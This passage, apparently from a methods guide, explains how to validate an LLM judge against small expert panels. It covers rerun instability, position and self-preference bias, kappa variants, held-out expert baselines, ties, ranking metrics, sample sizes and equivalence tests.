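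A study of top-choice agreement may have only 20 tasks, so changes are less likely to cancel out. At Yorke's rate, about four of the 20 outcomes would change on a rerun. Close calls are the most likely to change. On a rerun, 43.4% of the prompts that had been exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of those with the largest margins.

Other judges are more consistent. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while the highest rate for any judge was 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and more than one judge.

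A consistent judge may still be biased towards one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far the share of wins for the first position was from one half. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on every run, yet their shares were 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points from one half. More runs would have made these results more precise without removing the bias. A judge can also have zero average bias even though many of its verdicts reverse when the order is swapped, if it favours the first position on some pairs and the second on equally many others. The organiser should therefore report the reversal rate as well as the average bias.

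Small changes to the prompt add further variation. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, the overall score fell by only half a point, but outcomes changed on 26.9% of prompts, compared with 21.2% for a plain rerun. With a shorter prompt for a verdict without reasoning, outcomes changed on only 5.6% of prompts between runs. The share of ties also rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, which may explain part of the added stability.

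### Favouring its own work

Language models now write many candidate pipelines, and the model judging them may have written some of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference in eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the models' names, giving 4,960 rankings.

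A model that ranks its own answer first may be correct. Ansari and colleagues therefore measured bias by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. If a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fourth on average, the bias was two positions.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. This bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins alone would have given different results because it leaves out how the other models ranked the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other models also ranked its answers highly, so its bias was only 0.97. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors, but still placed its answers 0.73 positions higher than the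 others did.

Hiding the authors' names does little to prevent this bias. The researchers repeated the rankings on 200 of the questions, this time labelling every answer with the model that wrote it. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning that resembled their own.

Removing the scoring criteria did not help either. On 100 questions, the bias without criteria was 1.26 positions. The judges picked the same top answer with and without criteria 87.1% of the time but gave the same full ranking only 16.1% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring for top-choice agreement, which uses only first place.

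The study ran each condition once, and its comparison with physicians is not yet complete. A model that disagrees with the other seven about its own answer could sometimes be right, since they are not a neutral standard. Still, it is unlikely that all eight were simply better at recognising the merits of their own work.

The length of a description may also affect its rank. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, though longer answers may also be more complete. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no link between length and verdicts on chatbot answers. Keeping descriptions similar in length is an easy precaution for a pipeline study, since candidate E's 60 ratios could otherwise fill several pages.

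### When the selector and the judge share tastes

Choosing a judge from a different company avoids the most direct form of self-preference, but models from different companies can still share preferences. This matters when a language model has already shortlisted the candidates, as happens in many agents.

Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, give an example involving research proposals. The MIRAI model predicts a paper's future impact from its title, abstract and date. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 proposals at a time, each combining an older paper with a recent one. In one version, MIRAI chose the recent papers and the best proposal. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 made both choices. A third version used a random recent paper and a single proposal, with no selection.

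GPT-5.4 then compared the results in 300 trials. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. It chose Claude's selections in 62% of trials and MIRAI's in 22%. When MIRAI was the judge, it chose its own selections 96.3% to 3.7%.

MIRAI's evaluation of its own selections is nearly worthless as evidence because it selected them for their high MIRAI scores. GPT-5.4's evaluation is harder to interpret because Claude may have chosen better proposals, or the two language models may have similar preferences because of similar training, as Li and Jacobson point out. Only later citations could show which selections had more impact. MIRAI ranked Claude's selections above the unselected proposals in 79% of trials, which is more informative because MIRAI had no part in producing either group.

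*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) measured how much a link between selection and judging can inflate results. It compared ways of combining answers from several models on 42 tasks. When judges that had no part in the selection replaced the original judges, win rates fell by 53% to 67%, but the order of the methods stayed much the same.

The organiser of a pipeline study should record which model wrote each candidate and which model shortlisted it. If agreement with the experts is much lower on tasks where the judge's first choice came from its own model family, self-preference is a likely reason.

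### Settings to fix in advance

The organiser should write down the judge's settings before anyone sees the experts' choices. The table shows one possible set for pairwise judging in the churn study.

| Setting | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version from a family that wrote and shortlisted none of the candidates, at temperature zero |
| Prompt | The exact wording, with the task description first and the same question and criteria the experts receive |
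| Order | All ten pairs in both orders, with a reversal counted as a tie |
| Ties | Half a win for each candidate; if two share first place, each counts as half a top choice |
| Runs | Five complete runs, with the wins added together |

These rules need 100 calls per task, or 4,000 for 40 tasks. The organiser should keep every raw reply, because the provider may withdraw the model. An older version of Gemini Pro disappeared from the platform during Ayyagari's study, which ruled out a planned comparison.

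Without fixed settings, an organiser can try several prompts and report the one that agrees best with the experts. Suppose eight prompts would each match the experts half the time in the long run. On a sample of 20 tasks, the best-scoring prompt would match on about 66% if their results were independent. Real prompts for the same judge give related results, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still be due to chance. Yorke's alternative is to choose a few other reasonable setups in advance, run each more than once and report them all.

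## Calculating agreement and the baselines it needs

The same choices can produce several agreement figures, depending on how the organiser counts them. In an invented study, three experts and the judge each pick one of five candidates on each of 12 tasks.

| Experts' choices | Tasks | Judge's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 4 | Matches them on 3 |
| Two agree and one dissents | 6 | Matches the majority on 4, the dissenter on 1 and nobody on 1 |
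| All three differ | 2 | Matches one expert each time |

### Four figures from one set of choices

Comparing the judge with each expert separately gives 36 comparisons, of which 20 (56%) are matches. Nine matches come from the three unanimous tasks on which the judge agreed with the panel, eight from the four split tasks on which it agreed with the majority, one from a task on which it agreed with the dissenter, and two from the tasks on which all the experts differed. The 56% is the probability that the judge agrees with a random expert on a random task, which is how *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines agreement for LLM judges.

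The majority figure is higher. At least two experts agree on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the judge matches them on seven of those, or 70%. Counting the two tasks without a majority as misses lowers the figure to 7 out of 12, or 58%, but this penalises the judge on tasks where there was no majority choice to match. The 70% figure excludes those tasks, so readers also need to know how many there were.

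Under the most lenient count, the judge agrees with the experts if it matches any member of the panel, which it does on 10 of the 12 tasks (83%). The same choices could therefore be reported as anywhere from 56% to 83% "agreement with experts", depending on the counting method.

### What guessing would score

A judge that picks at random among K candidates matches a given expert with probability 1/K, which is 20% here. It matches the majority choice with the same probability, because that choice is also a single candidate.

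The chance that a random pick matches at least one expert depends on how many different candidates the experts chose. It is 20% on the unanimous tasks, 40% on the split ones and 60% where all three experts differ. The average is (4 × 20% + 6 × 40% + 2 × 60%) / 12, or about 37%. Larger panels raise this figure. If ten experts chose all five candidates between them, any answer from the judge would match.

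Cohen's kappa puts agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With 56% observed and 20% expected, kappa is 0.44. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, suggest reading kappa in terms of disagreement. The judge and an expert disagree 44% of the time and random picks would disagree 80% of the time, so the judge has a little over half the disagreement of a random picker.

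There are several ways to calculate pₑ. The simplest, which statisticians call the Brennan–Prediger version, treats every option as equally likely. Cohen's own version uses how often each rater chose each option:

pₑ = Σₖ p₁ₖ p₂ₖ,

where p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the shares of items on which the first and second rater chose option k. A third version, Scott's pi, assumes that both raters have the same habits and averages their shares. The choice often matters little. Vanbelle and colleagues work through an example in which two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart recordings, and the three versions give 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68.

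For pipelines, the equal-chance version usually makes more sense. Candidate A on one task is unrelated to candidate A on the next, so how often a rater chose A is uninformative. Cohen's version becomes meaningful if the letters mean the same thing on every task, for example if agent E wrote every candidate E. Suppose the judge and the experts each choose agent E's pipeline 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40%, and an observed agreement of 56% gives a kappa of only 0.27.

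That correction may be too harsh. If agent E does write the best pipelines, a shared preference for its work reflects knowledge rather than luck. *Judging the Judges* (2024) also objects that Cohen's version adjusts for average differences between raters, even though a comparison should measure those differences. *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* recommends reporting Cohen's kappa together with the equal-chance version, which is easy and shows how much the result depends on the choice between them.

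Kappa can also be low when raters hardly disagree. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts rate a chemistry assistant's answers. The experts' majority vote was never negative for relevance or clarity, so a judge had almost nothing to distinguish. Granqvist and colleagues attribute the low kappas for these two criteria largely to this imbalance and advise reading raw agreement alongside them. A pipeline study would have the same problem if it asked whether each pipeline was acceptable and nearly all of them were.

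### How often the experts agree with each other

The 56% also needs a human figure next to it. Three experts form three pairs on each task, which makes 36 pairs in all. All three pairs agree on each unanimous task, one agrees on each split task and none agrees where everyone differs. Expert–expert agreement is therefore 12 + 6 = 18 out of 36, or 50%. For N tasks and R experts, the general formula is

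(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ(mᵢₖ − 1) / (R(R − 1)),

where mᵢₖ is the number of experts who chose candidate k on task i.

Vanbelle and colleagues point out that "agreement" among more than two people can also mean that all of them agree or that a majority does. In the example, those figures are 33% and 83%. Some of the medical studies they discuss did not make clear which calculation they had used. The judge's 56% should be compared with the average over pairs, because both measure agreement between two individual raters. On this measure, the judge agrees with an expert slightly more often than a second expert does.

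### Why a majority vote flatters the judge

Many studies instead compare the judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between pairs of experts. This favors the judge, because a majority vote is easier to match than an individual's vote when the panel outvotes each member's odd choices. In the example, the judge appears to have a large lead, 70% to 50%.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose each task has one favourite, which every expert independently picks with a probability of 70%, and an expert who does not pick it chooses at random among the other four. Two such experts agree on 51% of tasks. An expert with the same habits would match the majority of three others on 65% of the tasks where those three have a majority. The 14-point gain comes entirely from comparing the expert with a majority instead of with one other expert.

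Real data show the same effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with individual human coders and then with the majority of three coders. Switching to the majority raised agreement by an average of 0.08 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance, like kappa, and can handle more than two raters. Taking a majority across models instead raised alpha by 0.07, so the gain comes from voting rather than from using human coders. Granqvist and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the experts' majority more than the experts agreed with each other, but warned that the comparison "is not symmetric" for this reason.

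*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people choose the more persuasive of two arguments. Pairs of people agreed 56.0% of the time, while a language model matched the majority 72.0% of the time. In the same results, an average of 65.2% of people were on the majority side. The model's lead over that share is about 7 points, instead of the 16 points it leads by when compared with pairwise agreement.

The fair solution is to score a human against the same target as the judge. The organiser leaves out one expert at a time and, where the other two agree, checks whether the held-out expert and the judge match them. On the four unanimous tasks, the other two always agree, so the held-out expert matches them in all 12 cases. On the six split tasks, the other two agree only when the dissenter is left out, which adds six cases and no matches. The held-out expert's score is 12 out of 18, or 67%.

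The judge matches the same pairs in nine of the 12 unanimous cases and four of the six split ones, for a total of 13 out of 18, or 72%. The apparent 20-point lead shrinks to one case out of 18.

The table applies the same idea to other targets. In every row, the judge and the expert are trying to match the same people.

| Target | Judge | Random pick | Another expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 20/36 = 56% | 20% | 18/36 = 50% |
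| Two experts who agree | 13/18 = 72% | 20% | 12/18 = 67% |
| At least one of two experts | 27/36 = 75% | 30% | 24/36 = 67% |

The organiser can also bias the comparison towards the experts by scoring each expert against a majority that includes that expert's own vote. The experts then match the majority in 24 of 30 cases, or 80%, which makes the judge's 70% look poor.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* shows how comparison with a held-out human can remove a model's apparent advantage. Nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. The language model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating, compared with 0.23 among the students themselves, so the model seemed to do better than the students. But a held-out student's alpha with the median of the other eight was 0.40. The model's shortfall was not statistically significant, so the data do not settle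 which was better.

In other cases the judge keeps a smaller lead. In *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing a set of medical language models, clinicians and an LLM judge compared pairs of answers to clinical cases. Across 1,325 pairs, two clinicians agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.223, while the judge agreed with the most common verdict of the other clinicians at 0.361. A held-out clinician reached 0.309 against that same verdict, so most of the judge's apparent lead came from comparing it with the most common verdict instead of a single clinician's.

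A panel of three is barely large enough for this method. In the example, half of the 36 possible cases are excluded because the other two experts disagree, and two thirds of the remaining cases come from four unanimous tasks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* gives four raters as the minimum for a pooled rating to remove much individual noise.

### Looking only at the disputed tasks

An organiser might use disagreement among the experts to identify difficult tasks and see how the judge does on them. On the eight tasks where the panel was not unanimous, the judge agrees with individual experts in 11 of 24 comparisons (46%), while pairs of experts agree in only 6 of 24 (25%), so the judge seems far ahead. On the four unanimous tasks it seems far behind, because the experts agree with each other 100% of the time and the judge agrees with them only 75% of the time.

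Neither result is a fair test, because the experts' own choices decided which group each task went into. *Beyond correlation* (2024) gives the extreme case, where two people disagree about an item and a random third label therefore agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other. On items with many disputes, even a random labeller may look as good as a person.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested this explanation on summaries of computer code. GPT-4-turbo had beaten the held-out human baseline by 0.43 in alpha on disputed summaries. The researchers then treated one of the three human raters as the judge and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The human judge had a similar lead, of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead in the same set-up was only 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's success on disputed summaries is therefore not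 evidence of superhuman judgement.

With a larger panel, the organiser can avoid the problem by using the choices of one group of experts to sort the tasks and those of another group to test the judge. This takes six experts if each group has three. With a small panel, the organiser can sort tasks by something other than the experts' choices, such as the gap in measured performance between the best two candidates.

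### Testing whether the judge could replace an expert

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the held-out comparison into a yes-or-no test. For each task and each held-out expert, the test checks whether the judge or that expert agrees better with the rest of the panel. In the 12-task example, the judge agrees better in eight of the 36 cases, the expert agrees better in five, and they tie in 23.

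Calderon and colleagues' main summary figure is the probability that the judge is at least as good as a random expert. With 8 wins and 23 ties in 36 comparisons, the judge scores (8 + 23) / 36, or 86%. Ties count for both sides, so the experts are also at least as good as the judge in 78% of cases. The test compares the two probabilities for each expert, with a small allowance for the judge because a language model is cheaper. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples, far more than the 12 tasks here.

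Their test requires the same people to judge every item, which is hard to arrange when each item is five long pipelines. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by replacing one human label per item with the language model's and checking whether agreement within the panel falls. In the example, replacing a random expert on each task would raise average pairwise agreement from 50% to about 54%. The test repeats the replacement on many random resamples of the items and, by default, tolerates up to 10% more disagreement.

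Omar and colleagues ran the test on 201 combinations of a judge and a dataset. The judges passed in 35% of them with a standard prompt and in 47% when each judge used its best prompting method. Choosing the method after seeing the results raises the second figure. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the humans' own alpha is below 0.2, because the humans then have little shared opinion for a judge to preserve.

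Another approach is to measure the judge against the range of agreement among people. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 language models score 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with a reference answer. Three human experts had scored each answer as well. The average kappa between two humans was 0.801. Han and colleagues calculated each model's average kappa with the individual humans and converted it to a z-score:

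z = (κ of the model − mean κ between humans) / standard deviation of κ between humans.

Han and colleagues first removed models whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the humans' average. Of the 36 that remained, 23 had a z-score between −1 and 1, which they call "human-like", and four had a z-score above 1, which they call "super-consistent". These four agreed with the humans more than the humans agreed with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether this is because the four models are more reliable or because they ignore subtleties.

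Comparing the model with individuals avoids the advantage of a majority vote, but the method is weak because its standard deviation comes from only three pairs of humans. The four super-consistent models had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the human average, and all four would have counted as human-like with a cut-off of 1.5.

The 12-task example shows how unstable such a score can be. Suppose the first expert dissents on three of the split tasks, the second on two and the third on one. The three pairs then agree on five, six and seven tasks, and the judge's z-score is 0.8. If each expert instead dissents on two, every pair agrees on six tasks, so the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined, although the judge's 56% and the experts' 50% are unchanged.

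### What happens to ties

Dropping ties raises agreement because ties are mostly cases where someone found the choice difficult. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested their judges on 576 pairs of answers where all the clinicians had given the same verdict, with "equal" as one option. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The second column of figures leaves out every pair that counted as a tie for either the clinicians or the judge.

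| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.4% | 86.1% | 495 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.5% | 84.8% | 488 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 71.4% | 85.7% | 453 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 66.1% | 84.3% | 428 |

Gemma's kappa rose from 0.583 to 0.715 when ties were excluded. Its percentages imply that it matched the clinicians on only about 14 of the 81 pairs that dropped out. Excluding ties also hides most of the gap between Nemotron and Gemma, which fell from 10 points to less than 2 because a quarter of Nemotron's pairs had disappeared. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same agreement as Nemotron with ties, 65.5%, but reached only 74.4% without them, because its disagreements with the clinicians were more often about which answer was better.

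Counting reversed verdicts as ties can also lower agreement. When Gemma judged each pair in only one order, it called far fewer ties and its agreement was 78% to 79%. The clinicians had picked a winner on most of these pairs, so a judge that also picked one was more likely to match them, even if its choice depended on the order.

The choice of pairs affected agreement even more than the ties did. Of the 1,325 pairs that at least two clinicians had reviewed, 576 were unanimous. Gemma's agreement with the most common verdict of the other clinicians was 77.1% on the unanimous pairs and 61.6% on the full set.

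Ties can also widen the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with humans on 84.9% of MT-bench comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.511. With two equally likely answers, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the difference between the two kappas probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% leaves out comparisons that the humans called a tie. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the same model had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.898, close to the 0.91 that chance correction alone would predict.

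Suppose the judge in a pipeline study matched the majority's choice on 7 of 10 tasks but declared a tie for first place on two of the three it missed. Dropping those two tasks would raise agreement from 70% to 88% (7 of 8), even though the judge did not pick a single winner on either one. Awarding half a point when one of the two tied candidates is the majority's choice would put agreement at 80% at most.

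The human baseline needs to treat ties the same way as the model's agreement figure. In the 2023 MT-bench data, GPT-4 leads the human baseline by 3 or 4 points when the two match, but the lead would appear to be 22 points if GPT-4's 85% without ties were compared with the humans' 63% with ties. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, avoids this by reporting agreement with and without ties and giving a human reference figure for each.

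### Agreement on the whole ranking

Top-choice agreement ignores everything below first place. If the experts rank all the candidates, *Kendall's tau* can compare the full lists. It looks at every pair of candidates and checks whether the judge and the expert put them in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs in the same order, D is the number in opposite orders and n is the number of candidates. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and random rankings average 0. Five candidates make ten pairs.

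When some candidates tie, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses a version called tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)),

where n₀ is the total number of pairs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings.

*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) defines *top-k overlap* as the number of candidates that are in both the judge's best k and the expert's best k, divided by k. With k = 1, it is the same as top-choice agreement with one expert. Picking at random from n candidates gives an overlap of k/n on average, so 60% is no better than chance for the top three of five.

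Suppose an expert ranks the five churn candidates D, A, C, E, B. One judge swaps the first two. Another keeps D first but reverses the other four.

| Judge's ranking | Same top choice | Kendall's tau | Weighted tau | Top-2 overlap | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, C, E, B | No | 0.80 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| D, B, E, C, A | Yes | −0.20 | 0.16 | 50% | 33% |

Only the second judge matches the top choice, but it ranks the leaking candidate B second. That would matter to a company that found D too expensive to run and took the next candidate on the list. The clinical comparison described earlier found a milder version of this pattern, in which judges and specialists agreed on the best model but not on the order of the rest. A company that will use only the first choice gains nothing from the first judge's tau of 0.80 if A is much worse than D.

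*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the weighted tau in the table because ordinary tau gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top. In each ranking, a candidate gets a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and a pair's weight is the sum of its two candidates' weights. Weighting narrows the gap between the two judges, but the one that missed the top choice still scores higher.

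Weak candidates inflate tau as well as top-choice agreement. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a comparison of 75 search systems in which tau between the language model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.89. Without the 15 lowest-ranked systems, tau fell to 0.84. The effect can be much larger with only five candidates. If two of them are obviously broken, a judge that puts those two last but otherwise orders the candidates at random will have an average tau of 0.6, even though it picks the expert's favourite from the three working pipelines only a third of the time.

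## How much a small expert panel can establish

If a judge matches the experts on 7 of 10 tasks, its top-choice agreement is 70%, but a repeat of the study could easily give 50% or 90%. Another ten tasks might include more close calls, and another panel might care less about simplicity. Even for the same churn table, if an agent writes five new pipelines, choosing between them may be easier or harder.

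Most published intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In Narayanan's comparison of experts with crowdworkers, the judge agreed with only one of the panels. Both panels' average ratings were reliable, so correcting for noisy ratings would not have revealed a problem with either. Someone who had recruited only one panel could not have discovered by adding more summaries that the result depended on the panel. The organiser can check the effect of the candidates more easily, by drawing a second set of five for some tasks and comparing the agreement on the two sets.

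### What 7 matches in 10 can show

The simplest calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that each has the same probability of a match. For 7 matches in 10, the exact 95% interval for that probability is about 35% to 93%. The lower limit is the probability at which 7 or more matches would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the probability at which 7 or fewer would.

For a judge that picks at random among five candidates, the probability of at least 7 matches in 10 is

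Σ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 10,

or about 0.0009. Even this small study therefore rules out random picking. It cannot show that the judge is as good as an expert, because the interval includes 50%, which might be well below what another expert would score, and 90%, which might be well above it. If there had been only two candidates per task, a random picker would have got at least 7 matches 17% of the time, so the same result would not even have ruled out guessing.

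The number of tasks needed for a margin of error *d* is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where *p* is the expected agreement. At 70% agreement, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 81 tasks and a margin of 5 points takes about 323. If an expert spends ten minutes on each of five pipelines, 81 tasks take 67 hours and 323 take 269 hours.

### Several experts on the same task

Asking three experts about each task triples the number of choices but yields less than three times the information. In the invented study, the judge's 56% agreement came from 36 comparisons on only 12 tasks. If one candidate is plainly the best on some task, the judge and all three experts will probably pick it, and the three matches mostly show that the task was easy.

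Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of experts per task and ρ is the correlation between their results on the same task. If ρ is 0, one expert's match says nothing about the next expert's. If ρ is 1, the judge always matches all of them or none. With three experts and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 36 comparisons are worth only 18 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 16 points to 23. At that correlation, 12 tasks can never be worth more than 24 independent comparisons, however many experts join.

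In practice, ρ is unknown, and a dozen tasks give only a rough estimate of it. The organiser can avoid estimating it by using a *bootstrap* over tasks. This means drawing 12 tasks at random from the original 12, allowing repeats and keeping all the choices on each task together, then recalculating the agreement. The organiser does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With so few tasks, the interval tends to be slightly too narrow.

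If the same three experts assess every task, the interval still describes agreement with only those three people. Suppose the judge matches one of them 50% of the time, another 56% and the third 62%. Treating the three as a random sample of experts gives a margin of error of 15 points for the judge's average match rate across experts. With ten experts whose rates varied by the same amount, the margin would be about 4 points.

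### Ten pairs of research reports

*The Alien Space of Science*, a small but careful study, used GPT-5.5 to rank 38 research reports produced by an AI system, based on 224 comparisons. To check GPT-5.5's rankings, the researchers recruited 50 paid participants online for the blind comparison of ten pairs described earlier, with five people per pair. All had a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI.

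The judge agreed with 68% of the individual choices (95% interval 54% to 80%, from a bootstrap over pairs). Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The judge matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. The researchers conclude that the judge "tracks the expert consensus more closely than a typical individual rater".

The comparison of 68% with 58% is fair because both figures measure agreement with one individual, and resampling whole pairs accounts for the five people having seen the same reports. The interval also lies above 50%, the score expected from guessing. A t-interval, which allows for the small sample of ten pairs, is a little wider at 51% to 85% but still excludes 50%.

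Matching the expert majority in 8 of 10 cases is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The exact 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from about 44% to 97%, and coin flips would match at least 8 of the 10 majorities about 5% of the time.

The claim that the judge beats a typical expert depends on the 10-point gap. The paper gives no interval for that gap, but the published totals are enough to calculate one. Only two patterns of votes produce all three agreement figures, and only one of those also produces the published interval of 54% to 80%. In that pattern, the experts were unanimous on one pair, split four to one on six pairs and three to two on the other three. The judge went against the majority on one four-to-one pair and one three-to-two pair.

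With these votes, the judge's lead over the experts has a 95% interval of about −4 to +24 points. If the judge had reversed its verdict on two more of the four-to-one pairs, its agreement would have fallen to 56%, below the experts' figure.

The judge also does better than a held-out expert when we compare each with the majority of the other four experts. Excluding ties, the judge matches the majority in 34 of 41 cases and the held-out expert in 29. Using the same four experts for both avoids a small imbalance that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* notes in its own comparison, which scores the judge against the whole panel and the held-out human against one person fewer. However, the 41 cases come from only ten pairs.

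The study therefore gives fair evidence that GPT-5.5 does better than guessing on these reports, but only weak evidence that it does better than an expert. The researchers call their human study small and describe a larger one as a natural next step. Independent replication would also be useful because two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work and sells research-discovery tools.

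### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Small studies often report that the judge and the experts did not differ significantly. Suppose the judge matches a reference panel on 5 of 10 tasks and a held-out expert matches it on 8. Both match on 4 tasks, only the expert on another 4, only the judge on 1, and neither on the last. The exact McNemar test, the usual choice for paired results like these, gives a p-value of 0.375, so the difference is not significant, although the judge matched the panel 30 percentage points less often. With so few tasks, the test would find no significant difference for almost any judge.

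An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that any difference is small. The organiser sets a margin in advance, the smallest difference that would matter, and the judge passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The standard method, two one-sided tests, checks each direction separately. A *non-inferiority test* checks only that the judge is not worse by more than the margin. This is usually what an organiser needs, because very close agreement with the experts is no reason to reject a judge.

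These tests need many tasks. For an 80% chance of showing that a judge is less than δ worse than an expert, when the two are in fact equally good, the approximate number is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / δ²,

where *q* is the share of tasks on which exactly one of them matches the panel. If *q* is 30%, a margin of 10 points takes about 186 tasks and a margin of 20 points takes about 47.

The test also has to measure the right thing. In *AI Judges in Design*, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues compared five AI judges with two experts who had rated 934 sketches of milk frothers on a scale from 1 to 6. They counted a judge as equivalent to an expert if the data showed that their average ratings differed by less than 1 point. They chose this margin because the experts' ratings differed from each other by an average of 1.08 points across the study.

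Three novices with some training had rated the same sketches. On creativity, one novice passed the equivalence test against the first expert, with an average rating 0.88 points away from the expert's. But the rank correlation between their ratings was −0.02, so the novice's ratings gave no indication of which sketches the expert thought creative. A difference test on the same ratings gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁷, so the ratings were both "equivalent" and significantly different, and neither test measured whether the two people ranked the sketches similarly. An AI judge that saw no example ratings failed the equivalence test because its ratings were 1.88 points away, although its rank correlation with the same expert was higher, at 0.11.

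Edwards and colleagues ran nine checks, not just this test, including correlation and overlap between the top-rated designs. For most of them, an AI judge passed if its score against an expert was no more than 20% worse than the experts' score against each other. In the creativity run they report in full, the best AI judge, which used OpenAI's o3 model, passed seven of the nine checks against one expert and four against the other. The 20% rule is lenient when experts hardly agree. The experts' kappa for creativity was only 0.24, so an AI judge needed only about 0.19 to pass that check.

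The organiser of a pipeline study should test the difference between judge–expert and expert–expert agreement on the top choice, because average scores can be close even if the judge and the experts never pick the same pipeline.

### The alternative annotator test

The test by Calderon and colleagues is a non-inferiority test of this kind. It works as follows.

1. Leave out one expert. On each task, calculate the share of the remaining experts whom the judge matches and the share whom the left-out expert matches.
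2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the expert's, and give the expert a point if the reverse is true. A tie gives both a point.
3. Average the points over all tasks. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's average is higher than the expert's average minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every expert and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, the share of experts against whom the judge's result remains significant. The judge passes if the rate is at least one half.

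Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The correction in step 4 is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It suits this test because the comparisons overlap, as each expert also serves as a reference for the others. With three experts, a single comparison counts as a win on its own only if its p-value is below 0.009, but all three count as wins if the largest p-value is below 0.027.

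Suppose that on 50 pipeline tasks the judge does better than a left-out expert on 12, worse on 11 and equally well on 27. The judge then does at least as well as the expert on 78% of tasks, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 76%. If the other two experts give similar results, the judge beats all three with an allowance of 0.2, where the p-value for the first expert is about 0.014, but none with an allowance of 0.1, where it is 0.11. Beating an expert at 0.2 means only that the expert's percentage is probably less than 20 points higher than the judge's.

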